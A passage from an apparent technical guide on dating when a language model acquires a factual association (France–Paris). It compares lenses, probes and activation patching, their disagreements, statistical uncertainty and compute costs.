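The lenses give an earlier acquisition step than the output only because their rule is easier to pass. At step 60,000, the model already ranks "Paris" above the other capitals, but its mean probability is 0.41, too low for the output rule. The model cannot pass the patching test before it ranks "Paris" above the other capitals, because copying the vector after the last layer just reproduces the output of the France run. The test also requires the model to have learned the capital of Italy. So only the probe adds much to what the output already shows about when the model learned the fact.

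### The probe succeeds and the lenses fail

At step 40,000, the probe ranks "Paris" first from layer 20 onward, but no lens decodes it at any layer. The model may be able to recognise the capital before it can recall it. The probe may also respond to the weaker fact that "France" and "Paris" often occur together.

To check whether a probe has detected a fact or only an association between words, the researcher can give it a false statement that pairs the same words, such as "The largest port in France is Paris". If the probe scores this as highly as the true statement, it has detected only the association. If the score is low, a multiple-choice question at the same checkpoint would show whether the model can use what the probe found. Removing the probe's direction should then make the model's answers worse.

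Even if all this works, layer 20 dates recognition and not recall.

### The tuned lens succeeds and the Jacobian lens fails

In the final model, the tuned lens reads "Paris" from layer 12 onward, and the Jacobian lens only from layer 17 onward. The tuned lens may be turning "France" into "Paris" by itself, or the Jacobian lens may be missing an answer that is already present at layer 12. Layer 12 is 38% of the way through the network, not far above the depth where Jacobian lens readings stop being mostly noise.

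The other tokens that the Jacobian lens ranks highly at layers 12 to 16 help explain why it misses "Paris" there. If "France" is among them, the lens works at those layers, and the tuned lens has probably derived "Paris" from "France" itself. If the top tokens make no sense, the Jacobian lens's failure to find "Paris" is only weak evidence that those layers don't represent it.

Two swaps at layer 14 give stronger evidence. The researcher swaps the lens directions for "France" and "Italy" in one run, and those for "Paris" and "Rome" in another. If only the country swap changes the answer to "Rome", the model probably still has to retrieve the capital after layer 14, and the tuned lens's onset of 12 is too early. If the city swap also works, "Paris" was probably already there and the Jacobian lens failed to detect it. If neither works, the test is inconclusive, because swaps often fail for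 concepts that are only weakly present along their lens directions.

### The answer is readable but patching has no effect

At layers 17 to 19 of the final model, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both decode "Paris" at "is", but when that vector is copied into the Italy run, the answer is still "Rome". The model may not use the information that the lenses decode. Alternatively, the copied vector may have held a usable "Paris", but later attention layers attended to "Italy" and brought "Rome" back in.

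The researcher can test this in the France run by blocking attention from "is" to "France" after layer 17. If the model still answers "Paris", the vector at "is" already contained all the information about France that the model needed. In that case, patching failed because the Italy prompt supplied a competing answer. If the model no longer answers "Paris", it still needed information from the "France" position, and the lens reading was premature or too weak to matter.

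This test does not fully separate the answer from the country either. If the vector contained only "France" and "capital", later MLPs might still produce "Paris" from it after the block. Ruling that out would require repeating the layer 14 swaps at layer 17.

### Patching works but no lens reads the answer

At step 80,000, patching changes the answer starting at layer 22, but no lens decodes "Paris" before layer 25. This is the least surprising of the four disagreements, because the patched vector may encode the country, which later layers then map to its capital.

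The researcher can test what a vector contains by copying it from "The language of France is", which the model would complete with "French", into "The capital of Italy is". If the patched model answers "Paris", the vector must have contained the country, and the model combined it with the relation in the second prompt. An answer of "French" would be ambiguous, because the vector could contain the finished answer or just the country and the relation.

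Path patching, which "How to use and interpret activation patching" recommends as a later step, restricts a patch so that it affects only one chosen component. The researcher can use it to send the vector from layer 22 straight to the output or only through particular later layers. The direct route is closely related to the logit lens, since both leave out the later layers. If the patch works only through later MLPs, those MLPs probably still had to process the vector before it could affect the output.

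The patch may also have worked through activity that never occurs on real text. To check for this, Liu and Chen record each later MLP neuron's normal range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then hold the neurons within those ranges during the patched run. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on activity outside the normal range. That figure comes from a search for a direction that excluded the main ones, so it should not be applied to copying whole vectors, but the check takes little extra work.

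### How certain the onset layer is

The ten wordings give a rough idea of the error. Suppose the Jacobian lens first reads "Paris" in the final model at layers 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 19 and 22, depending on the wording, and keeps reading it at every later layer. The rule requires eight wordings, so the onset is the eighth-lowest value, 17.

A bootstrap shows how much this result depends on the choice of wordings. The researcher draws ten values from the list at random, allowing repeats, and finds the eighth-lowest again. Over many repetitions, the result is layer 17 about 68% of the time, layer 19 about 25% and layer 22 about 7%. The researcher should therefore report "layer 17, possibly as late as 22".

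The two methods may still differ even though that range includes 20, the onset for patching. Both used the same wordings, so their onsets can be compared wording by wording. If the lens gives the earlier onset for nine of ten wordings, the difference is unlikely to be luck. With ten independent wordings and no real difference between the methods, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Wordings of one question are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

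Resampling the wordings does not cover errors in the lens itself, which the researcher can estimate only by fitting a second lens.

### Answers longer than one token

If the question were about India, the model would have to produce "New" and then "Delhi". To score the whole answer, the researcher appends it to the prompt and multiplies the probability of "New" by the probability of "Delhi" given "New".

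Long answers tend to have lower probabilities, and correcting for length can change which answer ranks first. Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.2 and then "Delhi" a probability of 0.95, which multiply to 0.19 for the whole answer, while "Rome" has 0.25. "Rome" ranks first by whole-answer probability, but "New Delhi" ranks first by the average per token (the geometric mean), which is 0.44.

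The rule in this example partly avoids the problem because it compares each answer's probability with that same answer's probability when the prompt has no subject. If the total probabilities without a subject are 0.01 for "New Delhi" and 0.05 for "Rome", naming India makes "New Delhi" 19 times as likely and "Rome" 5 times as likely. The onset layer should still come from the first token, since "Delhi" is easy to predict after "New". Candidates that share a first token, such as "New Delhi" and "New York", need a second test.

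Gurnee and colleagues offer ways to construct a Jacobian lens direction for a name that spans several tokens, but they suspect these methods can be improved.

### What the design costs

The unit of compute below is one forward pass of one token through the model. The figures are for eight-token prompts and count a backward pass through the frozen model as one more forward pass.

The output test needs ten wordings for each of 102 subjects (France, "the country" and the invented countries), which makes 1,020 prompts and 8,160 tokens per checkpoint. The logit lens can use the same runs. The probe needs its 2,000 training statements plus 40 candidate answers for each prompt, or 342,400 tokens in all.

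Patching with one comparison country in one direction takes 640 runs (32 layers × 2 positions × 10 wordings). Adding Japan as a second comparison country and running every patch in both directions brings this to 2,560 runs, or 20,480 tokens.

The tuned lens takes far more compute. Belrose and colleagues' published settings require about 65.5 million tokens of text. Training also passes each of the 32 readings forward and backward through the unembedding. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this roughly triples the compute, to the equivalent of nearly 200 million tokens per checkpoint and 1.2 billion for all six.

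The published Jacobian lens uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Each prompt needs one forward pass and 4,096 backward passes, so the total is equivalent to processing about 524 million tokens. Ten prompts were enough in Gurnee and colleagues' tests and would reduce the total to about 5.2 million, but a researcher should confirm that using more prompts barely changes the onset layers.

Patching a fact therefore takes more compute than reading an existing lens, but far less than fitting one. At these settings, fitting a tuned lens to one checkpoint takes about as much compute as patching 9,600 facts. It makes sense to patch before fitting any lens when studying a single fact, but fitting a lens becomes worthwhile for thousands of facts.

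A sweep over individual attention heads would multiply the number of patches, and attribution patching can then save most of the work. It estimates the effect of each patch as

effect ≈ g · (a_France − a_Italy),

where a is the activation in each run and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation in the Italy run. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes how this can fail, so the components that matter most for the conclusion still need real patches.

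| Method | Labels needed | Tokens per checkpoint | A positive result means… | Likely false positive | Likely false negative | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | correct answer, for scoring | 8,160 | the model can answer in this format | a lucky guess | unfamiliar format | score the whole answer |
| Logit lens | correct answer, for scoring | none beyond the output test | the answer is in a form the output step can read | a shortcut from the subject's name | the layer uses a different basis | one token at a time |
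| Tuned lens | correct answer, for scoring | about 200 million | an affine map can forecast the answer | the lens looks up the answer | later layers discard the answer | one token at a time |
| Jacobian lens | correct answer, for scoring | 5.2 to 524 million | the vector tends to make the model say the answer | a strong general association, as between France and Paris | early layers, or no matching single token | needs an extension |
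| Truth probe | true or false, for other facts | 342,400 | the activations separate the right answer from wrong ones once the model has read them | words that often occur together | too few or unsuitable training statements | read after the last token |
| Patching | answers for two or more subjects | 20,480 | the vector is enough to change the answer | abnormal activity, or the country mistaken for the answer | later layers restore the old answer | score the whole answer |
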